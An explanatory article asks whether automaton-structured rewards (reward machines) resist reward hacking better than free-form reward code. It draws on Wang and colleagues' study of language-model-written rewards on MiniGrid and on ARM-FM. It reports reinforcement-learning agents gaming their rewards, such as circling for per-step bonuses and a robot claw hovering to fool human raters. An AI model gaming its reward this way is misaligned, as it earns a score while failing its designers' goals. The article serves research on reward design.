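# Do automaton-structured rewards resist gaming better than free-form reward code?

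## Two ways to write a reward, and what gaming it means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. A person, or now sometimes a language model, writes the rule that produces the numbers, usually as ordinary code. An alternative is a reward machine, an automaton with a handful of states. It changes state when named events occur and gives reward on those changes. Its inventors wanted faster learning, but other researchers have since recommended it, along with related formats from logic, as a defence against gaming. An agent games a reward when it earns a high reward by behaviour that does badly on what the designer wanted.

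### The agent and its reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state s of the environment (on a grid, the square it stands on and whatever else can change), chooses an action a, and arrives in a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the next state and the reward don't depend on what happened earlier.

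The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

The standard teaching example is an office on a grid, from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced reward machines. The agent moves in four directions. It picks up coffee by standing on the coffee square, delivers it by standing on the office square, and breaks a decoration (here, a vase) by stepping on it. The designer's true objective, as distinct from the reward someone writes for it, is to get the coffee to the office and keep the vase intact.

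Free-form reward code may use any available variable and any arithmetic. A plausible version for this task pays for delivery, fines the agent for the vase, and adds a little for every step in the right direction:

```python
def reward(prev, pos, memory):
    target = OFFICE if memory["coffee"] else COFFEE
    r = 0.0
    if dist(pos, target) < dist(prev, target):
        r += 0.1              # one step nearer to the current target
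    if pos == VASE:
        r -= 0.5              # the vase breaks
    if pos == COFFEE:
        memory["coffee"] = True
    if pos == OFFICE and memory["coffee"]:
        r += 1.0              # delivery, which ends the episode
    return r
```

The code has a loophole. A step towards the target earns 0.1 and a step away carries no penalty, so an agent that shuffles back and forth between two squares earns 0.1 on every second step. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, shuffling for ever has a discounted return of about 5.0, compared with about 1.8 for a direct delivery in nine steps. The best policy therefore never delivers the coffee. A loop that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward is called a positive reward cycle. Alechina and Logan warn in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* that an agent may cycle without reaching its goal if the reward for steps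 towards it is too high.

### The same task as a reward machine

A reward machine is defined over a short list of events, also called propositions, each of which is either true or false at a given step. In the coffee task, the events are "coffee", "office" and "vase broken". The machine has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, and some terminal states that end the episode. A transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the events that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state. A reward function δᵣ takes the same inputs and returns the reward, which is a number. The coffee task needs only two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "carrying coffee".

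| Machine state | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | vase broken | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, vase intact | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | vase broken | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | office, vase intact | done | 1 |
| u₁ | neither office nor vase broken | u₁ | 0 |

At each step, a labelling function L(s, a, s′) identifies which events occurred, and the machine receives only those events as input. On the grid, L compares the agent's position with three known squares.

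Suppose the agent starts next to the office and enters it on the first step. The labelling function returns "office", but nothing in the row for u₀ matches, so the machine stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. On the second step the agent crosses an empty square, which produces no events, no change of state and a reward of 0. On the third it reaches the coffee, and the machine moves to u₁, again with a reward of 0. On the fourth it crosses the empty square again, and the reward is still 0. On the fifth it re-enters the office, the machine moves from u₁ to "done", and the reward is 1. The event trace, which is the sequence of the labelling function's outputs, is {office}, { }, {coffee}, { }, {office}. If the agent had hit the vase on the fourth step, the episode would have ended there with no reward.

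The agent entered the same office twice and received a reward of 0 the first time and 1 the second. A reward that depended only on the current square would have been the same both times. This reward also depends on the machine state u, so the agent learns a policy over pairs (s, u), and any standard learning algorithm still applies.

Definitions vary in detail. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines separate accepting states for success and rejecting states for failure beyond recovery. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes a machine that gives a reward of 1 after the agent has reached a red triangle, a green object and a blue object that is not a triangle, in that order. Its labelling function has to recognise colours and shapes, which is much harder than comparing positions on a grid.

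### What counts as gaming

The shuffling agent is gaming its reward code: high reward, no coffee. The literature also uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for this. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea exact. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the written reward and J₂(π) for its return under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

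J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards meets this definition if some change in behaviour raises the written score and lowers the true one, even if no agent ever makes that change. Over all stochastic policies, almost every pair of different rewards meets it.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the written reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is safe as long as the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. If it rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, even though the owner values the two rooms more. Whether leaving things out of a reward is harmful therefore depends on how much the omitted things are worth together compared with those that remain.

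A reward can also look sound until one knows the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, reports a case from the strategy game StarCraft II. A benchmark rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, but one of the game's races has shields that grow back. The agents learned to spare those units, let the shields recover, and attack again. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the two together define the task.

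### Shaping that leaves the best policies alone

The bonus of 0.1 in the coffee code is a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress that makes learning faster. A sparse reward comes at only a few moments, in the coffee machine only at the end, so an agent that moves at random may take very long to find it. A dense reward comes at nearly every step and guides the agent from the start. But a carelessly chosen bonus changes which policy is best.

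Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and adds to every step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, each discounted γΦ(s′) term cancels the −Φ term of the following step, leaving only the first and last terms. If the final potential is zero, the added reward totals −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the coffee code, a potential that falls with distance from the target would subtract roughly as much reward for stepping away as it adds for stepping nearer, so the agent would no longer gain reward by shuffling back and forth.

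Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) compute a potential from the automaton itself in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment by the same group. They treat the machine as a small decision problem, calculate the value of each machine state, and use the negative of that value as Φ. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, this gives Φ(u₀) = −0.9, Φ(u₁) = −1 and zero for both endings.

| Move | Written reward | Shaping | Total |
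|---|---|---|---|
| stay in u₀ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ (coffee) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stay in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to done (delivery) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| u₀ to failed (vase) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to failed (vase) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that breaks the vase receives up to 1.0, but this does not change the best policy, because shaping adds 1.0 to every option. An agent in u₁ that idles for ever also collects 1.0 (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 and so on), while one that delivers immediately gets 2.0. Toro Icarte and colleagues regret the positive reward for a bad ending but cannot remove it, because the guarantee requires equal potentials at all endings. On the grids, shaping helped two of their three learning methods but not the third, which splits the task into subtasks and learns a policy for each. It did not help in continuous environments.

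The guarantee is relative to the reward underneath. If that reward ignores the vase, shaping preserves the neglect faithfully.

### What the automaton can and cannot express

Any reward machine can be written as a few lines of code that keep the machine's state in a variable, look up that state and the current events in a table, update the variable and return the reward. Code with memory can therefore do everything that a reward machine does. The memory is necessary because, as Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a reward based on state and action alone cannot express "go to the target and then come back", since the right reward on the path depends on which leg the agent is walking. Comparing an automaton with memoryless code thus tests the effect of memory, not of automaton structure.

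But an automaton can distinguish only the histories that a regular expression can, so it cannot count without limit. It can track three deliveries, with one state for each, but it cannot check that there were as many deliveries as orders when the number of orders is unbounded. Some extensions get round this limit. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, list machines with a stack and machines with counters, and note that two counters are enough to encode anything a Turing machine can compute. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds memory so that agents can learn tasks that ordinary reward machines cannot capture, and argues that the more precise task definition also helps against errors that come from underspecified objectives. Each extension lets the designer write more of what they mean, but this is in tension with the case for automata as a restriction,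 because it brings the format closer to the general-purpose code it was meant to improve on.

How much an automaton restricts the reward also depends on the version. In the original definition, each move the machine makes (or each machine state, in the later version) has its own reward function over s, a and s′, so a machine with one state can reproduce any Markov reward. The faulty coffee code can be rewritten as such a machine with exactly the same rewards, including the shuffling loophole. It needs only two working states because the code remembers a single bit. A "simple" reward machine, like the one in the table for the coffee task, gives fixed rewards that depend only on events and the machine state, so it can't calculate rewards from distances. But a designer can still bring the loophole back by adding a "moved nearer" event that earns a reward of 0.1.

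The labelling function is often itself free-form code or a trained model. Detecting "vase broken" may mean comparing two coordinates in a grid world, or applying a threshold to a camera image in a real room. A reward machine removes arithmetic from the assignment of rewards, but detecting events can still require some.

### Why people expect automata to resist gaming

Automaton-structured rewards were first proposed mainly to help agents learn from less experience, not to prevent gaming. Toro Icarte and colleagues observed that learning algorithms treat the reward as a black box even though a person programmed it, and proposed showing the agent the program's structure. One of their methods takes each real step and calculates what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states. An agent that reaches the office without coffee therefore still learns the way there, which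 it will need later. They scored their agents on the grids by average reward per step, scaled so that the best possible policy under the machine gets 1. This score measures how fast an agent learns to satisfy the machine, but it cannot reveal gaming because it takes the machine's reward as the standard.

More recently, Alechina and Logan made the claim about gaming explicit in the slides for their course *Reinforcement Learning with Declarative Specifications* (course page dated July 2026), which list "mitigates reward gaming" among the benefits of specifying rewards in a logical language. Ambadkar (2026), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, likewise presents logical specifications as an answer to reward hacking. There are three reasons behind the claim, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

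**Explicit structure** lets a reader see the stages of the task and the reward for each. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that ordinary reward design mixes two problems, what the agent should accomplish and which numbers will help it learn, and that a separate specification keeps them apart. In the 2018 office machine, the last transition gives a reward of 1 for "office", whatever else is true. The later version gives it for "office and no decoration broken". The two machines behave alike on the original grid because no square carries two marks. But in an office where the agent could knock over the vase while setting down the cup, the older machine would give full reward for a broken vase. A reader can find this fault in the label on a single transition, yet the machine in Alechina and Logan's slides has the same transition eight years later. Testing whether explicit structure helps would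 take trials in which people or software look for planted faults in automata and in equivalent code, before any training. The size of the machine will matter, because an automaton that software derives from a logical formula can, in the worst case, be doubly exponential in the formula's length, which is too large for a person to read.

**Checkable semantics.** A simple reward machine has a finite table and an exact meaning, so software can check, for example, whether any event trace with a broken vase earns the final reward. Designers can also start from temporal logic, a formal language for describing order in time. The coffee task is written G ¬vase ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office), which means that the vase is never broken and that the agent at some point gets coffee and, at that moment or later, is in the office. Software translates the formula into an automaton that gives reward only when the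 task is complete. Alechina and Logan state that any optimal policy for such a machine satisfies the formula if any policy can. According to Bansal, logical specifications also make the learned policy easier to test and verify.

Their version gives a reward of minus infinity for a violation, which deters the agent from risking one. The coffee reward machine above gives 0 for a broken vase. Suppose its agent can choose between a ten-step route with an even chance of breaking the vase and a safe route of twenty steps. With γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth about 0.19 and the safe one about 0.14, so the agent takes the risky route even though the event list and the detector are correct. Evidence on checkable semantics would consist of proofs that state their assumptions, and of cases where a check found a fault that later training would have exploited.

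**Sparse events.** An agent can't collect the same reward twice if the reward machine gives it only once, on entry to a terminal state. Alechina and Logan agree that a terminal reward can stop cycling, but they warn that learning may take very many trials and sometimes fails completely. Sometimes the agent also learns the wrong behaviour, and nobody notices until something unexpected happens. Free-form code can be sparse too, since three lines can give 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. A reward machine with a loop can keep giving rewards indefinitely, as in the running task where Toro Icarte and colleagues gave a simulated robot 1,000 for every lap. To separate the effect of format from that of sparsity, an experiment needs sparse code as a third condition beside dense code and the automaton. If sparse code resists gaming as well as the automaton does, the automaton format isn't the source of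 the resistance.

### Why others doubt it

Critics first object to what the event list leaves out. The reward machine for the coffee task gives the same reward for hot and cold coffee, and for a cup that the agent has half emptied on the way. Temperature and fullness are **omitted constraints**, conditions that the designer had in mind but did not write down. The Stanford CS221 course slides *aligning rl systems* make the same point about a related method that adds safety limits alongside the reward. Unsafe conditions that the limits do not capture may still emerge, which the slides call constraint hacking. Ambadkar, who advocates automaton-structured rewards, names coarse and under-specified formulas as a main weakness. The strongest evidence for this criticism would be episodes in which every event is correctly reported and the machine accepts the result, but the designer immediately rejects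 it.

**Side effects** are changes to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not account for. For example, an agent may wedge open a fire door because the shortest path runs through it. Neither format penalizes side effects by default, but free-form code can read any variable, so a designer could subtract a small amount for every object out of place. A simple reward machine would need an event that fires when the number of displaced objects crosses a threshold, and only that crossing would affect the reward. To compare the formats, it would be useful to measure what trained agents alter outside the event list under each one, with the same designer and the same knowledge of the task.

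**Detector exploits** cause the labelling function to report the wrong events, while the automaton stays intact. Dharna and colleagues describe an early case in which people watched video of a robot claw and rated whether it had grasped an object. The claw learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. A classifier that reported the event "grasped" from the same camera could make the same mistake, and even a flawless automaton would then reward a grasp that never happened. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering with sensors as a special case of reward hacking, and Ambadkar mentions misaligned predicates, which are events whose formal test does not match their name. Researchers can test for detector exploits by comparing the reported event trace with what happened. They can also train once with the real detector and once with perfect labels,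 and if the gaming disappears with perfect labels, it came from the detector.

Few experiments change only the reward's format. A team that replaces code with an automaton often also moves from dense to sparse reward. When a language model writes the reward, the prompt may change too, or a person may repair the automaton by hand before training. Any of these differences could explain a drop in gaming that the team attributes to the format.

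## Reward code from a language model on key-and-door tasks

Puzzles with a definite goal are good for detecting gaming because researchers can check whether the agent reached the goal instead of relying on the reward it collected. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used such puzzles in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* to study why rewards written by language models go wrong. All their rewards are free-form Python code, so their results give a baseline for automaton-structured rewards on the same tasks.

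### The two puzzles

Both tasks belong to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees a 7×7 patch of squares and has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent in DoorKey must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green goal square. DoorKey-8×8 uses a grid eight squares wide. KeyCorridor is harder to explore. According to the foundation's *Key Corridor* page, an object is behind a locked door, the key is hidden in another room, and the instruction gives no clue to where the key is. Wang and colleagues used its smallest layout.

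Both environments give a reward only on success:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit).

An agent that runs out of time gets 0. Picking up the key or opening the door earns nothing, so the reward is sparse.

### How the language model writes a reward

Wang and colleagues gave a language model a description of the task and asked it to write a Python function that adds shaping to the environment's reward. The main experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. They then trained an agent on the resulting reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

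At every step, the function receives the observation, the action, the environment's reward and some named facts, such as the agent's position, what it is carrying and a short text about what just happened. It also receives a dictionary, called `state` in the code, that keeps its contents from step to step and empties when a new episode begins. The dictionary lets the code pay for something once only. The sketch below combines a one-time bonus and a repeated bonus, both of sizes that occurred in the generated code:

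```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    r = reward
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"].lower() and not state.get("door"):
        r += 0.25              # once per episode
        state["door"] = True
    if action == 2:            # 2 means "move forward"
        r += 0.02              # every time
    return r, state
```

The study covers 13 environments: nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, two that involve reaching for a target and two that involve running or hopping. Most conditions have ten random seeds, and each seed has its own generated function. In the one-shot condition, the model writes the function once and the agent trains for 3,000 episodes. In the iterative condition, a first agent trains for 500 episodes as a probe. If that agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, the model receives its old code, the success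 rate, the mean reward and any automatic warnings, and writes a new version. After at most three of these rounds, a fresh agent trains for the full 3,000 episodes. For comparison, other agents train without shaping, with hand-written shaping, or with a general-purpose bonus for unfamiliar observations.

### What walking in circles earns

One reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave +0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high reward, but reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues use the term "reward flooding" for this kind of failure, in which rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

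How much reward an agent can earn by circling depends on the step limit, which the Farama Foundation's page does not specify. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives a limit of 640 steps for DoorKey-8×8 and calculates that a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747. *StructRL* (2026) gives a limit of 360 for the 6×6 grid. Both limits are ten times the square of the grid's width.

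The tightest circle on a grid alternates one forward step with one quarter turn, so half of the 640 actions earn the bonus and the total is 6.4. Walking around the edge of a 3×3 block takes two forward steps for each turn, which raises the total to about 8.5. If the code rewards the forward action even when a wall blocks the way, an agent can earn 12.8 by facing the wall and repeating that action. The right-hand column applies the study's discount factor, γ = 0.99.

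| Behaviour in DoorKey-8×8 | Total reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| direct route, goal reward only | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| direct route, with the bonus on all 18 steps | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| tight circle until time runs out | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| circle around a 3×3 block | 8.5 | 1.34 |
| pushing against a wall, if that counts | 12.8 | 2.00 |

The second row overstates the reward for the direct route, because some of its steps must be turns, a pick-up and a toggle. Without discounting, circling earns far more than the direct route. With discounting, the tight circle is worth about as much as solving the puzzle, and only the wider circle is clearly better. The function therefore has a loophole, but the incentive to circle is weaker than the undiscounted totals suggest.

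The goal is hard to find by exploration, which makes the problem worse. An agent without shaping reached it in only 2.3% of episodes, whereas a shaped agent earns the forward bonus the first time it moves. PPO can therefore improve the agent's circling for thousands of steps before the agent ever reaches the goal. A low success rate is not enough to identify gaming, because the circling agent succeeded slightly more often than the unshaped one, which had no bonus to game. The circling agent's high reward and observed behavior together revealed the gaming.

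### One-time and repeated bonuses

A one-time bonus is much safer than one the agent can collect repeatedly. Wang and colleagues compare it with potential-based shaping in which the potential is the sum of the bonuses for milestones already reached, but the two match only approximately. For a key bonus of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, exact potential-based shaping would add 0.198 when the agent picks up the key, subtract 0.002 on every later step, and subtract 0.2 at the end. The generated code omits the subtractions, so the agent keeps the bonus even if it never finishes, but it can collect the bonus only once. With bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, an agent that stops after earning both gets 0.45, while one that continues to the goal gets nearly 1 more.

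Wang and colleagues print the successive versions of one reward function for DoorKey-8×8. The first had these two one-time bonuses and also paid 0.01 per step for holding the key, so an agent that holds the key for 600 steps collects 6 from holding it alone. In the probe, the agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. The second version dropped the holding bonus and rewarded reaching a new furthest point to the right, which raised success to 67%. The third had larger milestone bonuses and reached 78%. The last removed the exploration bonuses and added a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. An agent trained on it for the full 3,000 episodes succeeded 99% of the time.

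A simple reward machine whose only events are "key", "door" and "goal" cannot reward forward steps, because it does not receive that information. But it can reproduce the holding bonus exactly, by giving 0.01 on the transition that stays in the "has key" state. A short event list therefore prevents flooding from forward-step rewards but not from the holding bonus. To prevent both, the designer also needs a rule that transitions without progress give no reward, and ordinary code could follow that rule too.

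The generation prompt told Haiku to use one-time bonuses and avoid continuous rewards, but some of its functions still gave rewards at every step. An instruction in a prompt is a weaker safeguard than a restricted format or a program that rejects functions with repeated rewards.

### Which function the model happens to write

The main comparison gives the share of successful episodes among the last 100 of training, averaged over ten seeds.

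| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms (finding a goal across four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The hand-written rewards are also ordinary code, so the free-form format does not prevent an agent from solving DoorKey-8×8 every time. But shaping can hurt performance. One-shot rewards lowered success by more than 14 points on the small DoorKey grid, which agents solve without help, and in FourRooms every kind of shaping in the table did worse than no shaping.

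One-shot rewards on DoorKey-8×8 averaged 58.3% success, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so most functions worked either nearly always or hardly ever. To find out whether the functions or the training seeds caused this, Wang and colleagues took five generated functions and trained five agents on each, with different seeds. The choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance in success (95% interval 66% to 100%), the training seed for about 0%, and interactions and noise for the remaining 4%. On KeyCorridor, the function's share was 50%, but the interval, 0% to 90%, is too wide to tell how much the choice of function mattered.

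On DoorKey-8×8, the agent's success depends mostly on the reward code the model writes. An automaton format could help a great deal if it made bad functions less likely, but so could anything else that filters them out. Wang and colleagues generated three functions independently, gave each a short probe and kept the best, without diagnosing what was wrong with the other two. Success on DoorKey-8×8 rose to 92.3%.

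Results on LavaGap, where the agent must cross a gap in a stream of lava, also depend heavily on how success is measured. The paper's main results give success rates of 88.8% with refined rewards and 64.3% with one-shot rewards. A later passage, citing "corrected task-success accounting", gives 54.4% and 38.2%. The rate without shaping is 64.4% in both places, so under the corrected count, refined rewards do worse than no shaping.

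### Better prompts and stronger models

The rise from 58.3% to 97.6% suggests that diagnosing the faults in a reward makes it better. Several controls complicate that account.

On DoorKey-8×8, success with one-shot rewards stayed at 57.9% when agents trained for 4,500 episodes, as many as refinement uses in total, so extra training does not explain refinement's advantage there. On KeyCorridor, the longer training raised one-shot success from 31.2% to 54.8%, which accounts for a large part of the gap with refinement.

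The wording of the feedback matters more. When the model received only the success rate, the mean reward and a request for something better, success after refinement was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor, compared with 97.6% and 86.7% with the full feedback. The full feedback combines warnings triggered by the probe with a list of common mistakes that is the same for every function. With the list but no triggered warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. The advantage of adding the triggered warnings is too small to distinguish from chance with ten seeds, so the general list may account for most of the improvement.

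In the most demanding control, Wang and colleagues gave the model a full specification of the interface from the start. The new prompt lists the number for each action, the codes for objects and every field that the function may read. It also tells the model not to let reward accumulate repeatedly. They ran this comparison with Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's more capable Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each refined reward started from the same function as its one-shot counterpart.

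| Model | DoorKey-8×8, one-shot | DoorKey-8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, one-shot | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

With a new prompt, Haiku's one-shot rewards improved from 58.3% to 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8, but the two figures come from separate runs and the prompt changed in more than one way. DeepSeek's one-shot rewards had nothing for refinement to fix on that task. None of the six differences between one-shot and refined rewards is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

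That result doesn't show that refinement is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of the ten seeds and left the other six unchanged, and four changed seeds are too few for the test to reach significance. The test randomly flips the signs of the differences and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Four nonzero differences allow 16 sign patterns, and two of them (all positive and all negative) give an average that far from zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for six comparisons multiplies this to 0.75, the value Wang and colleagues report.

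Haiku's figures for KeyCorridor raise a different doubt. Refined rewards scored 86.7% in the main experiment but 46.5% here. In a further five-seed test, they scored 55.2% with the usual interface and 86.8% after Wang and colleagues removed the text describing events. Inspection of the code suggested that this text led the model to write overly specific conditions. This is relevant to automata because their rewards depend entirely on events, but five seeds with standard deviations of about 40 points are weak evidence.

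A search without named diagnoses also did at least as well as refinement with them. The model wrote two reward functions, kept the better one and revised it twice using only its scores, with the same number of model calls and episodes as refinement. The search reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis, but neither difference is significant. Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems that generate reward code for robots, belong to this wider family of methods, but Wang and colleagues did not run either.

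On DoorKey-8×8, a fuller prompt came with a gain of about 21 points, and a different model with a gain of up to 20 more, even though all the rewards were free-form Python. These gains suggest how much a change of prompt or model could distort a comparison between code and automata.

### Telling gaming from other failures

Wang and colleagues sort failed reward functions into three types. Only the first, reward flooding, leads to gaming. In the second, semantic or API misunderstanding, the model gets the environment's interface wrong. It might treat action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left", or read a field that does not exist. In the third, weak shaping, the bonuses are too small to guide exploration. Misunderstanding was the most common type on the grid tasks, so many of the failures on key-and-door tasks were not gaming. Flooding was the most common type on the simulated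 robots, and weak shaping was rare.

These types of failure need different remedies. An agent never receives a bonus tied to a field that doesn't exist, so it has nothing to exploit and fails to learn. With weak shaping, reaching the goal still earns the most reward, but the agent gets too little help finding it. Documentation and automatic checks can deal with much of the second type, misunderstandings. Under the full specification, every initial and final function passed a check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers, yet Haiku's functions still failed on about half of the KeyCorridor episodes. The types can also overlap. If a function is meant to reward movement but mistakenly rewards action 0, the agent can game it by spinning on the spot.

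The researchers labelled the functions themselves. When a language model sorted the same functions, its labels matched theirs on 32 of the 34 that it assigned to one of the two main types, and on 71.4% overall. No independent group of people labelled the functions, so this agreement shows that a model can reproduce the categories but doesn't establish that the categories are right.

During refinement, software has to detect gaming without looking at the agent's behaviour. The study uses a high-return, low-success diagnostic, which reports reward hacking if the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. A second rule reports weak shaping if the mean reward and the success rate are both below 0.1. Five situations show where these rules give wrong results. The first, third and fifth come from the study, and the other two follow from the thresholds.

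| Situation | Mean reward | Success | Warning | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent circles for 0.02 per forward step | about 6 or more | 5% | reward hacking | yes |
| agent gets the key and opens the door for 0.5 each, but seldom finds the goal | about 1 | below 20% | reward hacking | no |
| code pays 0.01 per step for holding the key | any | 29% | none | no |
| bonus depends on a field that does not exist | near 0 | about 2% | weak shaping | no |
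| simulated robot runs well | about 2,000 | always 0% | reward hacking | no |

The second situation is the basic cause of false alarms on the grid tasks. The prompt allows bonuses of up to 0.5, so an agent that has learned two thirds of the puzzle can earn enough reward from its progress to cross the threshold. The definition by Skalse and colleagues compares two policies, but the diagnostic measures a single agent at a single moment, when an agent that is still learning can have the same two numbers as one that has successfully gamed the reward.

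In the third situation, the rule misses a fault. At a 29% success rate, none of the study's automatic warnings could trigger, but the model still removed the holding bonus. The refinement prompt always included a reminder not to add per-step bonuses, which is consistent with the finding that fixed advice was enough to produce much of the improvement.

It is uncertain how much the false alarms hurt performance on the grid tasks. When Wang and colleagues switched off the gaming detector, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% over three seeds, and they concluded that the detector had been triggering unnecessary revisions. But when they switched off another detector, for agents that stop improving, success fell to 18%. That detector needs more than 1,000 probe episodes and the probes had 500, so it could never have fired. The 53-point drop was therefore noise from rerunning the experiment,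 and it is larger than the apparent 29-point gain from switching off the gaming detector. In a separate test, raising the reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered success on KeyCorridor from 53.2% to 48.2%, even though the higher threshold should produce fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues kept the gaming detector partly as a safeguard on UnlockPickup, a related task with a box behind the door, although success there was 21% with it and 25% without.

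The warning rule was clearly faulty for the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success criterion, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even for a competent runner that collected a reward of about 2,000. The warning fired in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the reward is falling or has stopped rising. This eliminated the false alarms, but performance hardly changed. The hopping robot averaged 525 with the faulty rule and 472 with the new one, while a robot trained for 1,600 episodes on the standard reward averaged 882.

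## Reward machines from a language model on key-and-door tasks

A language model can also write the automaton. *ARM-FM* (Automated Reward Machines via Foundation Models), by Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), describes a system that turns a task description into a reward machine and trains an agent on it. A foundation model is a large pretrained model with many uses, in this case a language model that can also read images. The paper came out in October 2025, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published it in 2026. Several of its tasks are the MiniGrid puzzles on which Wang and colleagues tested Python rewards.

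Castanyer and colleagues list reward hacking as a weakness of hand-written dense rewards, and they call reward machines more structured and easier to verify. But their experiments measure learning and do not count cases of gaming. The evidence on gaming comes from the automata they print and their list of repairs people made.

### From a task description to an automaton

The system starts from a written description and an image of the environment. For DoorKey, the prompt describes the agent, key, door and goal, gives the mission in one sentence, and states that an episode ends with a reward of 1 at the goal or 0 at the step limit. A first model, the generator, then writes a reward machine as plain text, with separate lists of states, transitions and rewards. Any transition without a listed reward gives 0.

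The prompt instructs the generator to reward progress along the way, to use as few states as possible, and to define every event as a true-or-false fact about the environment. It forbids raw actions as events. This rule excludes the bonus for moving forward that led one of Wang and colleagues' agents to walk in circles. A prompt for Python code could include the same rule.

A second model, the critic, uses a checklist to assess whether the draft machine covers every important event, whether it contains unintended loops, and whether the size of any reward would allow reward hacking. The critic either approves the machine or lists the changes the generator needs to make in its next draft. A person can replace the critic in any round, in which case the generator receives the earlier drafts and criticisms along with the person's new comment.

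For DoorKey, this process produced the following machine after three rounds. A person checked it and changed nothing.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key) | agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (has key) | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ (has key) | agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ (door open) | agent is at the goal | u₃ (done) | 1.0 |

In all other cases, the machine stays where it is and gives no reward.

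A model then writes the labelling function as one short Python function per event, and another critic reviews the code. The functions may read the grid's contents, the agent's position and direction, and what the agent is carrying. "Agent has the key" is true when the agent carries an object of type "key". The function for "door is open" scans every square for an open door, which works because DoorKey has only one door. On a grid with several doors, opening any of them would trigger the event. Because the functions read the simulator's records, they avoid mistakes a camera-based detector could make.

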